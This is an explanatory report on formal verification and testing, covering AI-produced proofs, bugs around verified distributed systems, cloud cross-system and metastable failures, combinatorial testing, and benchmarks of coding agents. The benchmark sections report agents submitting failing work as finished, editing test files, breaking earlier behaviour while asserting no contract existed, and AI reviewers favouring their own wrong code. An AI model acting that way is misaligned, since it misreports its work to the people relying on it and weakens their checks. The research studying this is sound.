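Nobody had to read the 180 million lines of proof. According to *Pre-QED*, people do have to trust the harness, the formal model of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq and the computer it runs on. The harness defines what counts as correct, so if it calls only part of a library, the proof covers only that part. *Pre-QED* warns that harnesses written for fuzzing may not suit verification.

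The model covers programs that run in a single thread on RISC-V, an open processor design, and do not load other libraries while running. It does not cover problems between threads or faults in real hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a similar proof for x86, a much more widely used processor family that is harder to model. That project used AI models guided by human experts.

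According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In those cases the proof applies to the repaired code, so users benefit only after they install the repair.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that human oversight can stay constant however much code AI verifies. People write one generator that produces the specifications for a whole class of tasks, and they check only the generator. This is plausible for crashes, because the requirement is the same for every library and other people had already written the harnesses. It is much less plausible when each program has its own purpose, because no general rule determines, for example, whether the candle shop should charge tax when it sells a gift voucher.

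Claude also proved some stronger properties. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows a published standard written in ordinary language. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal version of the language's rules. The proof could not show whether those formal rules matched the real language, so the developers compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

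The closest AI counterpart to seL4 is the verification of xv6, a small operating system kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers verified it with Claude Code, which wrote most of the proofs. The researchers did not inspect the proofs, because Rocq checked them. But they planned the overall approach in detail, and their instructions to the agents came to about three times as much text as the paper. They were also heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers, and the choice of layers affects how much each proof has to establish.

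In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe the same shift in commercial work. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. The xv6 project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor. The proof has to assume that this model is correct, so models need checking too.

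## Failures between parts that each worked: verified distributed systems and cloud services

A proof about a program may have to make assumptions about the disk and the network as well as the processor. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such assumptions hold in three *distributed systems*, programs that run on several computers at once so that the service keeps running if one of them crashes. All three had machine-checked proofs.

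Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, keep a copy of the same data on every computer. The computers exchange messages according to a *protocol*, a set of rules that lets them agree on the order of all changes even when messages get lost. The third, Chapar, is a database in which nobody should see a change without the earlier changes that led to it, such as an answer without its question.

### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

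The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and documentation to find the assumptions each system relied on, then wrote tests that violated them. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
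|---|---|---|
| Code that joins the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The program deletes its old backup before it has saved the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check can never fail because it repeats its own condition |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success although the prover has crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in the joining code breaks Chapar's main guarantee:

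1. Client A stores the text "NA" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in another place.
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first change a second time.
4. The server checks whether it has already received everything that this change depends on. It has, so it applies the change again, and "NA" replaces "Request".
5. Client C reads "Reply" and "NA", which is an answer without its question.

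The proof rules out this outcome, but it assumes that the network delivers every packet exactly once. The joining code used UDP, a way of sending packets that does not guarantee this. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, and they suggested several fixes, including no longer using UDP.

In IronFleet, two small faults in the tools disabled verification. The prover, the program that searches for proofs, crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit version with 32-bit libraries. The verifier then printed a message that it had finished without errors, followed by another that the prover had crashed. The build tool stopped reading after the first message, so it accepted every program, including programs that asserted something false.

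IronFleet's specification also had a gap. Its code recognises repeated requests and carries them out only once, but the specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they had never meant to promise the feature. But a later change could break an application that relied on it, and the program would still pass verification.

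The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence that verification worked where it applied. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a one-year sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They explain that a verified component can fail only if its code contains an error and a matching error in the specification or the verifier hides it.

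But those 12 bugs were only about 2% of the sample. Data storage on single computers accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160. The verified systems were research prototypes without most of these features, so Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug totals. Still, the sample suggests that a proof of the protocol covers only a small part of what goes wrong in a working service.

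The remaining bugs in the verified systems came from wrong assumptions. The parts that contain those assumptions usually have only a few hundred lines, compared with tens of thousands in each system. The team built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, discusses verifying the operating system and the tools as well, which would expose the remaining mismatches but take an "incredible amount of work". The notes also suggest placing the boundary where the interface is narrow and its assumptions are simple. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its joining code, although three systems are too few to show that this was why.

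### Cloud services that each followed their own rules

Cloud services have far more boundaries of this kind, because they combine many systems developed by separate teams. In one Google outage, a monitoring program that was no longer in use reported a load of 0 for the service that manages user identities. Another system treated the 0 as the expected load and reduced the service's computing resources. The outage spread to YouTube and Gmail.

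Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, use the term *cross-system interaction failure* for an integration error between systems that each meet their own specification. They read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and attributed 11 of them (20%) to such failures. The 11 outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. The reports often give little detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Cloud companies also usually publish reports only on severe incidents.

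To study the causes in more detail, they collected 120 failures from the bug databases of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. One involved Spark, which analyses large amounts of data, and HDFS, which stores files. HDFS reports a size of −1 for compressed files. Spark checked that the size of every file was at least 0, so any job that read a compressed file failed. Both rules make sense separately, and a contract specifying what −1 means would have prevented the problem. Spark's developers changed the check to accept −1, but other programs that read file sizes from HDFS may still have the same bug.

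Of the 120 failures, 61 involved data passing from one system to another. Most of these came from basic matters such as names, addresses and data types. Another 39 involved settings or monitoring. In 18 of those, one system silently ignored or overwrote a setting meant for its connection with another system. The remaining 20 involved coordination, such as allocating computing resources.

Complicated interfaces caused more trouble than simple ones. Of the 61 data failures, 35 involved tables and none involved key-value pairs. The comparison is a little unfair, because only one of the connections studied was to a key-value database.

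The seven systems form 21 pairs, and the 120 failures were spread over 14 of them. Companies run different versions with different settings, so a test of one pair may not apply to another company's installation. Yet only 6% of Spark's integration tests include another system. Xu and Sun (2024) point out in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that as developers divide cloud services into smaller and simpler parts, the interactions between them become more complex and varied. Dividing a system more finely can therefore make each local check easier but leave more to check between the parts, as also happens when several AI agents write parts of one program.

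However, the code for these interactions is easy to find. Many systems keep it in separate modules called connectors, which make up less than 5% of the code. Developers fixed 115 of the failures by changing code, and 68 of those fixes were in a connector. But 46 of the 115 fixes only added a check or an error message, without changing the interaction.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether checking two systems together would find new problems. They chose Spark and Hive, a system for storing and querying tables, because this pair had the most known failures and fixes. They wrote 422 values through one interface and read them back through the same interface or another, using eight combinations of interfaces and three storage formats. About half the values were deliberately invalid.

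The test needed no detailed specification. It checked that valid values came back unchanged, that the system rejected or visibly corrected invalid ones, and that every combination behaved the same way. It found 15 discrepancies. For example, small whole numbers written through one of Spark's interfaces in one format could not be read back. Developers acknowledged nine of the 15 and confirmed two as bugs. Changing settings could resolve eight of the discrepancies, but Spark's SQL interface alone has more than 350 settings.

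### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some failures depend on how two systems respond to each other over time. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, the data-processing system Flink requested computing resources from the resource manager YARN every half second. If YARN had not responded yet, Flink repeated the outstanding requests and added new ones. This slowed YARN down further, and Flink eventually sent thousands of requests. The developers tried two workarounds over six months before they rewrote the interaction.

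In a *metastable failure*, an overload continues after its original cause has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which clients send 30 requests per time step to a server that can answer 35. If a client gets no answer within four steps, it sends the request again.

Suppose a short surge leaves 100 requests in the queue. The server needs about three steps to work through them, so no client sends a request twice. The queue shrinks by five requests per step and is empty after 20 steps.

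If the surge leaves 200 requests in the queue, a new request waits almost six steps, so every client sends its request a second time. The server now receives about 60 requests per step but can still answer only 35. The queue keeps growing even though the surge is over, and the server spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

Resending a request after a lost message and answering requests in order are both sensible, but together they can cause a metastable failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that such failures generally arise this way, from parts that each try to restore normal operation but disturb one another. In this example, the server can avoid the failure by answering new requests before repeated ones. The researchers also propose a method, which they call a modest first step, for proving that a combination of parts will recover from any disturbance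 of a given kind. One such proof covers many faults, including ones nobody has identified, but it has to consider the parts together.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them. The outages lasted from an hour and a half to more than three days, and engineers often had to turn requests away before the system could recover. At Twitter, a load test started such a failure in a service that had run for several years. The share of successful requests kept falling after the load returned to its earlier level, and recovered only after engineers restarted the service.

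Companies accept some of this risk because it saves money. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Separate tests of the cache and the database can both pass without revealing this, because the danger comes from how much the database depends on the cache.

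These failures are rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But safeguards such as resending requests can also cause these failures.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be inferred from the reliability of its components. Her examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in December 1999. The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and engineers knew that these could produce brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. The lander sent no data during its descent, but investigators concluded that the software most likely treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about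 40 metres above the surface.

According to Leveson, the legs unfolded normally and the software responded to the signals as its requirements specified, so neither had failed, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. She therefore recommends first identifying the accidents a system must avoid, then deriving from them what each part must and must not do.

Her argument is compatible with some local checking. If the software's contract had said that the sensors might give false signals while the legs unfolded, a check of the software alone could have found the error. But somebody has to think about the legs, the software and the engines together to know that the contract needs this sentence. So her argument is strongest against the hope that people can also divide up the work of deciding what to check.

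### Most failures need only a few conditions

Research on software testing gives more reason for hope. A failure that involves many parts of a system may need only a few conditions to trigger it, and tests of the whole system can then find it without trying every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. For example, a microwave oven that fails only when set to both high power and 20 minutes would have a count of two.

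*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, compares the NASA results with those for other kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by at most the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | NASA data system | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 17 |
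| 2 | 93 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 62 |
| 3 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. One possible reason is that programs rarely base decisions on many variables. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two.

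The data include only failures that somebody noticed and described well enough for the researchers to count the conditions. They could count them for only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls. A failure that needs ten conditions might never occur during testing, or might look like a random crash when it does. The 2010 guide also suggests that as developers fix the easy failures, those that remain will need more conditions, but the 2004 study found that failures in finished products did not generally need more conditions than failures during development.

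Failures between systems can be just as simple to trigger. Spark failed under a single condition, whenever it read a compressed file from HDFS. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal speed was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. A test at a high enough speed would have triggered the error without an unusual combination of conditions.

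### Eight tests for a billion combinations

A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, or however many the tester chooses. With three on/off switches, these four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

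In any two columns, all four combinations appear: off/off, off/on, on/off and on/on. Testing every combination of all three switches would take eight tests.

The saving grows with the number of settings. Thirty on/off settings have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, but eight tests are enough to cover every pair. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to construct them. In the first test, all the settings are off. In the other seven, each setting is on four times and off three times, and no two settings are on in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so this works for up to 35 settings.

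It is easy to see why this covers every pair. Take any two settings, A and B:

- Both are off in the first test.
- Both are on in at least one of the other seven, because two groups of four tests can't fit into seven without overlapping.
- Since the two groups differ but are the same size, there is a test where A is on and B is off, and another where B is on and A is off.

The number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. Lawrence and colleagues give a formula for the minimum, under which 100 on/off settings need 10 tests, 1,000 need 14, and a million need 24. Spark's 350 SQL settings would need 12 tests if they were all on/off settings.

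Total testing time grows faster than logarithmically, because each test runs the whole system. If the time for one run and the number of settings both grow in proportion to the number of parts, total testing time is log-linear, which is still far less than checking every pair separately would take. But a covering array is no longer a local check. It is efficient because a single test of 30 settings covers 435 pairs, and when a test fails, somebody still has to find out which pair was responsible.

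For the candle shop, testing every pair of conditions does not guarantee a test that combines a discount code, a foreign address and empty stock. According to the 2010 guide, 33 tests can cover every combination of three among 34 on/off settings, which would include this one. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of conditions combined, and it also grows quickly with the number of values per setting. With 20 settings of ten values each, covering every combination of four may take about 20,000 tests. Covering every combination of six takes at least a million, since any six settings already have that many combinations of values.

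To catch failures that don't crash the system, the tests also need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is correct. In Tang and colleagues' sample, 89 of the 120 failures appeared as crashes or failed jobs.

### Order, timing, load and unknown factors

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds that nobody can guarantee it finds every defect. The claim is most plausible when the outcome depends only on a list of settings, each with a few possible values.

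The method is weaker when the order of events matters. The 2004 study warns that it may not work as well for real-time software, and mentions the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complicated series of events made important processes block one another. The 2010 guide includes a variant of covering arrays for the order of events, but timing is harder to cover. For example, Verdi's backup bug loses data only if the computer crashes in the short interval between deleting the old backup and saving the new one. A tester who tries both "crash" and "no crash" may still miss that interval.

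Load causes a similar problem. In the simulated retry storm, the system recovers from a small surge but collapses after a larger one, so a test that includes a surge can pass or fail depending on the surge's size and length. Another bug in Verdi appeared only after one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others, when the code ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not cover.

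The tester also has to know which factors to include. Chapar's developers would not have listed "the same packet arrives twice" as a setting to vary, because they assumed it could not happen. Fonseca and colleagues partly solved this by basing their tests on what the operating system allows the network and disk to do, regardless of what the developers expected. Their tests found the duplicated packets and the lost backup, but missed the failure that occurred only with a backlog of 500,000 requests.

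## Coding agents given twenty requests in a row

A covering array tests a finished system, but a coding agent builds its system one request at a time, starting each request from whatever code the last one left behind, so people also have to decide when to check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when nobody checks until the end. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. They ran ten AI models as coding agents on every chain.

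### How the test works

To build a chain, Cuadron and Gupta looked for points in a project's history where the developers changed the code and its tests together. A language model wrote each request from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code. A typical request is about 500 words long, and the developers met it by adding about 50 lines of code.

The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation. It can see the code from earlier requests but does not remember writing it. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits its work when it considers the request done. A grader then runs hidden tests for this request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and it receives the next request whether or not the tests passed. The developers' own code passes all the hidden tests, so it is possible to pass them.

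A *silent miss* is a request that the agent submits as finished although its hidden tests fail. In the candle shop, the agent might try the basket only with prices in whole euros and not notice that it drops the cents from every total. The sales tax in step 8 would then be calculated from a wrong total, and nobody would have told the agent about the error.

### 95% of requests but 51% of chains

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when given them one at a time. They completed only 51% of chains, where completing a chain means passing all the hidden tests after request 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%.

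The formula pⁿ predicts most of this drop. If each request independently succeeded 95% of the time, all twenty would succeed only 36% of the time. By a stricter count, which requires every request to be right the first time and nothing to break later, the agents completed just under 40% of chains. The chance of a first failure stayed roughly constant along the chain, at 3% to 6% per request, and a constant rate predicts each model's strict score to within three points. In the other successful chains, the agents repaired their failures before the end.

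Inside the chains, the agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model. The grader counts a request as incomplete while a test from any earlier request still fails, so these figures are not comparable with the 95%. In about 18% of requests, the agent made no new mistake and failed only because an old one remained.

Different models also tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their failures were unrelated. As with voting, a second model is therefore less of a safeguard than its average accuracy suggests.

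### Checked code and unchecked mistakes

Agents could do worse late in a chain of requests because their earlier code contains mistakes, or because it works but is hard to build on. If mistakes are the problem, a good check after each step would be enough to ensure that the next step starts from correct code. If the code is hard to build on, checking each step would not stop the decline, because every step could pass while the project as a whole got worse.

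To separate the two, Cuadron and Gupta let an agent retry each request until its code passed the hidden tests. They then gave it the next request twice, once on this code and once on the developers' code. Across eleven models, success rates on the agent's code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged about one point lower. The comparison covers only stretches of requests that an agent could get right within a limited number of tries, so it may miss the projects where agents write the worst code.

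Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached the same conclusion with different data. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make each later change starting from the developers' code and from the agent's own code. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code. But the disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Two-thirds of the time, the agent's own code failed at least one earlier test before the next task began, and only 1.9% of the tasks started from such code ended with every test passing.

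In one example, an agent's first change split input into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

In BOBA-Bench, the request after a silent miss failed about 18 percentage points more often on average, counting only that request's own tests. Part of this increase arises because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code. The table gives the percentage of requests that failed.

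| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |

Harder requests account for about 9 points of Fable 5's 18-point rise, about 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 24, and none of Kimi K3's 15. The broken code accounts for the rest. The estimate for Fable 5 is so uncertain that broken code might explain none of its rise, but the effect is clear for the other two models.

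Most mistakes persisted, as only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, depending on the model. In BOBA-Bench, 73% of requests after the first use a function or module that an earlier request introduced, but the longest line of dependent requests in a typical chain has only about six links. A task in which every step used the previous result might therefore suffer even more.

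### What one message repairs

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal check. Whenever tests for the requests so far failed, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one round to repair the work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it was too small to rule out chance.

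In a related experiment with five models, the agent kept the conversation in which it had made the mistake, and it repaired 29% to 45% of its misses in one round. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as after a request that had passed from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, the next request failed 23% to 31% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because agents are more likely to repair the easier mistakes. But restarting the conversation without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the message.

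Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating a bare message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its misses after one bare message, 29% after up to four, and 45% after a single message that named the failing tests. The more detailed message also led to bigger changes, which broke a working test in 12% of rounds, compared with 7% for the bare message.

False alarms also do damage, as in Dastidar's formula. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten of Claude Opus 5.5's correct submissions, 9.5% of the needless repairs broke something, so about 1% of its correct work got worse. When they rejected half, the benefit of checking disappeared.

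### When a later request breaks an earlier one

In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent's changes for a later request broke a test that had passed before. Checking only the newest step would miss many of these regressions. In 38.5% of cases where a chain of requests first failed, the agent's code passed all the tests for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour.

One example comes from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 added three *decorators*, which are labels placed above a function. Two of them, when used alone, had to turn the function into a command. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three on one function and did not mention using one alone. The agent, GPT-5.6, looked through the project's history, found that the decorators were new, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then changed the two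 decorators so that they no longer created a command by themselves. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

The agent had written the code for request 8 itself, in a conversation it could no longer access. The interface required that a single decorator keep working, but nothing in the project recorded this. Five of the other models still passed request 9 on their first attempt.

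The agent could probably have found this mistake in an ordinary project, where developers usually keep old tests with the code. BOBA-Bench hides these tests, but when Cuadron and Gupta made them visible in a separate comparison, success on the next request rose by four to five points for the two models with reliable data. The regression rates are therefore probably too high for projects with a good set of tests and more realistic for projects without one.

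### The cost of rerunning earlier tests

Catching these regressions requires rerunning old tests. If each request has its own test suite, checking only the new work takes 20 suite runs for 20 requests. Rerunning every earlier suite as well takes 210, a total that grows quadratically with the number of requests. Rerunning only the most recent suites would save work but miss many regressions. When a chain's first failure broke an earlier request, the most recent request it broke was typically three back, and at least five back in about a third of cases.

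In BOBA-Bench, each check of all the work so far typically takes 16 to 17 seconds, and Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the computing costs a tenth of a cent. The twenty checks in a chain, which total 210 suite runs, therefore cost about two cents, while the agents' own model calls cost about $9 to $22. Even if the cost of a check rose in proportion to the number of earlier requests, checking would cost more than the agents' work only after more than 10,000 requests.

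But these projects are small. Half had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. Memon and colleagues report that code growth at Google has made developers wait longer for test results. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* adds that demand for testing grows by a double-digit percentage every year if nobody limits it.

The two-cent estimate also leaves out the work of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had already done. A typical chain has about 1,200 lines of new tests for about 2,200 lines of new code. Somebody also has to keep the tests up to date. By request 20, the developers had deliberately changed the behaviour behind about a quarter of the earlier tests. A checker that kept running those tests would raise false alarms, and an agent that acted on those alarms would undo requested changes.

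### Running only the tests that a change affects

A change to the candle shop's tax rules cannot break the test for uploading photos if the two share no code. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that finds which tests a change could affect in Python projects. It starts from the names that appear in a test, such as "basket_total", and finds every piece of code with one of those names. Then it looks up the names in that code, and so on. If a change touches any of the code found this way, the test has to run again. The tool leaves out some unlikely connections, because common names would otherwise connect almost everything.

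On 500 changes from ten projects, the tool skipped 69.9% of test files and reduced testing time by 45.6%. If it skipped the same share in a chain of 20 requests, about 63 of the 210 suite runs would remain.

But 30% of a total that grows quadratically still grows quadratically. For the total to grow linearly, each change would have to affect a limited number of old tests, however large the project became, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. In BOBA-Bench, however, the number of earlier requests that a new one draws on keeps growing along the chain. About 29% of requests use something introduced by the previous request, 21% use something from exactly ten requests back, and 27% use something from nineteen back. These figures are only a rough guide, because code can use an old function without changing it, and twenty requests are too few to reveal a long-term trend.

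The risk is that the tool skips a test that would have failed. Wang and colleagues' tool chose every affected test for 99.6% of changes, while an older one did so for 76.6%. If each change carried the same risk, the chance of skipping at least one affected test over 20 changes would be about 8% with the new tool and more than 99% with the old one. Most skipped tests would have passed anyway, so the chance of missing a real regression is lower.

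Facebook has used a trained model to choose which tests to run. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) reports that this method has at least a 99% chance of selecting a test that would have caught a regression. Google also saves work by testing many versions of its code together. Both methods are riskier with an agent that doesn't pause between requests, because several more requests may depend on a mistake by the time a test reveals it. *TDAD* (2026) moves the check earlier by giving the agent a list of the tests that its change might break, so the agent can run them and fix any damage itself.

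### Why the agents could not check their own work

In BOBA-Bench, agents already ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this hardly helped. Submissions that followed a successful test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta explain that the agents test what they wrote rather than what the request asked for. An agent that overlooks the cents when it writes the basket will probably overlook them in its test too.

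Having a second agent review the work did not solve the problem. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong submissions and a correct version of each by the same author. The reviewers could write and run tests, but on average they were right only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong submissions, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

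The task was harder than ordinary code review, because the agent that wrote each wrong version had already accepted it as correct. Some of the "wrong" versions may also have met the request as written. An AI judge that reran disputed failures concluded that in about 17% of all failures, the hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. Even if the same share applied to the reviewed code, a perfect reviewer would still have scored about 92%.

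BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and its fixed tests cannot measure whether the software suits the person who asked for it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its 61 tasks cover five programming languages, and a simulated user adds requirements as the work progresses. In one task, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when somebody drags a shape.

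The 12 models completed 40% of the tasks when given all the requirements at once and 52% when given them in stages. With up to two rounds of correction per stage, they completed 64%. But only 15.4% of the stages that failed became fully correct within those two rounds, and 11.4% of the requirements that the models had already met failed a later check.

Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had either skipped the steps a user would take in its testing or tested a stand-in, such as an internal function. In one case, a function for merging data passed the agent's test, but the running service still used the old code. On the tasks that no model solved, 32% of failures came from parts of the program handling the same data inconsistently, compared with 3% on tasks that some models solved.

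In the candle shop, the corresponding check would be to open the site, put two candles in the basket and pay for them. That would reveal a basket function that works but that no page calls. But the whole shop would have to be running, so the check would no longer be local.

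## Coding agents working in parallel: changes that pass alone and fail together

When agents work at the same time, each starts from the same code and may not see what the others are changing. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* from a program that keeps prices in a database. One agent adds a cache to make recently used prices faster to find, and changes the function that updates a price so that it also removes the old price from the cache. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

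Each change works alone. But suppose the merged program has a price of 100 in its cache, and the shopkeeper uses the new function to lower it to 80. Customers still see 100, because the new function doesn't clear the cache. The cache relies on every price update clearing it, but this rule didn't exist in the code the second agent started from. Git, the program most developers use to merge changes, gives no warning, because it only detects edits to the same or neighbouring lines.

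### Counting the failures that need both changes

Xia and colleagues call this kind of failure *interference*. They count a test failure as interference only if the test passes with each change alone and fails with both. They merge the exact changes they tested alone, so differences between two runs of an agent can't affect the result. They leave out any pair in which a change fails the tests for its own task.

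Xia and colleagues first tested each separate change with only its own task's tests, but tested the merged code with both tasks' tests. This produced false interference. If one agent's change alone broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge, so the combination seemed to have caused it. Some agents had also edited the test files. When Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran all the tests in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

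The corrected definition may itself miss some real interference between new features. A test that calls the bulk update fails when only the cache is present, because the bulk update doesn't exist yet. The count therefore excludes this test, even though it is the one that would reveal the stale price.

### Almost none in reviewed changes, almost always in constructed ones

Xia and colleagues applied this measure to Django, a large open-source framework for building websites. They took 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had reviewed and accepted. The two changes in each pair edited at least one file in common. Agents then redid the tasks without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and only one test failed in that run.

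They also built 36 tasks around 12 of Django's existing functions. In each task, a script changed a function by renaming it, adding a required argument or returning the result in a different form, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the function. In one task, the script renamed a function that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent's code called the old name, so it worked alone and crashed after the merge. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the agent's code passed alone and failed after the merge. They defined interference this way for these tasks, so the gap in the definition doesn't matter here.

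Neither figure measures how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary, unreviewed work. Django's developers had probably fixed any incompatibilities before accepting the changes, and Xia and colleagues had removed pairs that Git could not merge. In the constructed tasks, by contrast, the script always broke the function's old interface and the agent had to use that function, so failure was almost certain. Measuring the ordinary rate would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

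In the constructed cases, when the agent received a short message about the other change, for example that a function had a new name, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. In some of the failed runs, the agent edited the shared function itself and caused a merge conflict. The messages were accurate and described a finished change, so the experiment does not show how well agents can inform each other while both are still working.

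### Two tasks that affect each other

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of tasks. In 85 pairs, the tasks conflict because they require different changes to the same code. One such pair involves a function that checks whether a name is valid. One task is to make the rules stricter, so that the function rejects accented letters and reserved words. The other is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". A single function can do both, but Git can't produce it by merging two separate rewrites.

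In the other 70 pairs, the tasks are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to work together. In a simple failure, a search function returns a list when the code that calls it needs a dictionary.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 of the conflicting pairs and 35 of the complementary ones. The table shows the share of pairs solved and the number of tokens used, relative to one agent that receives both tasks.

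| Arrangement | Conflicting: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
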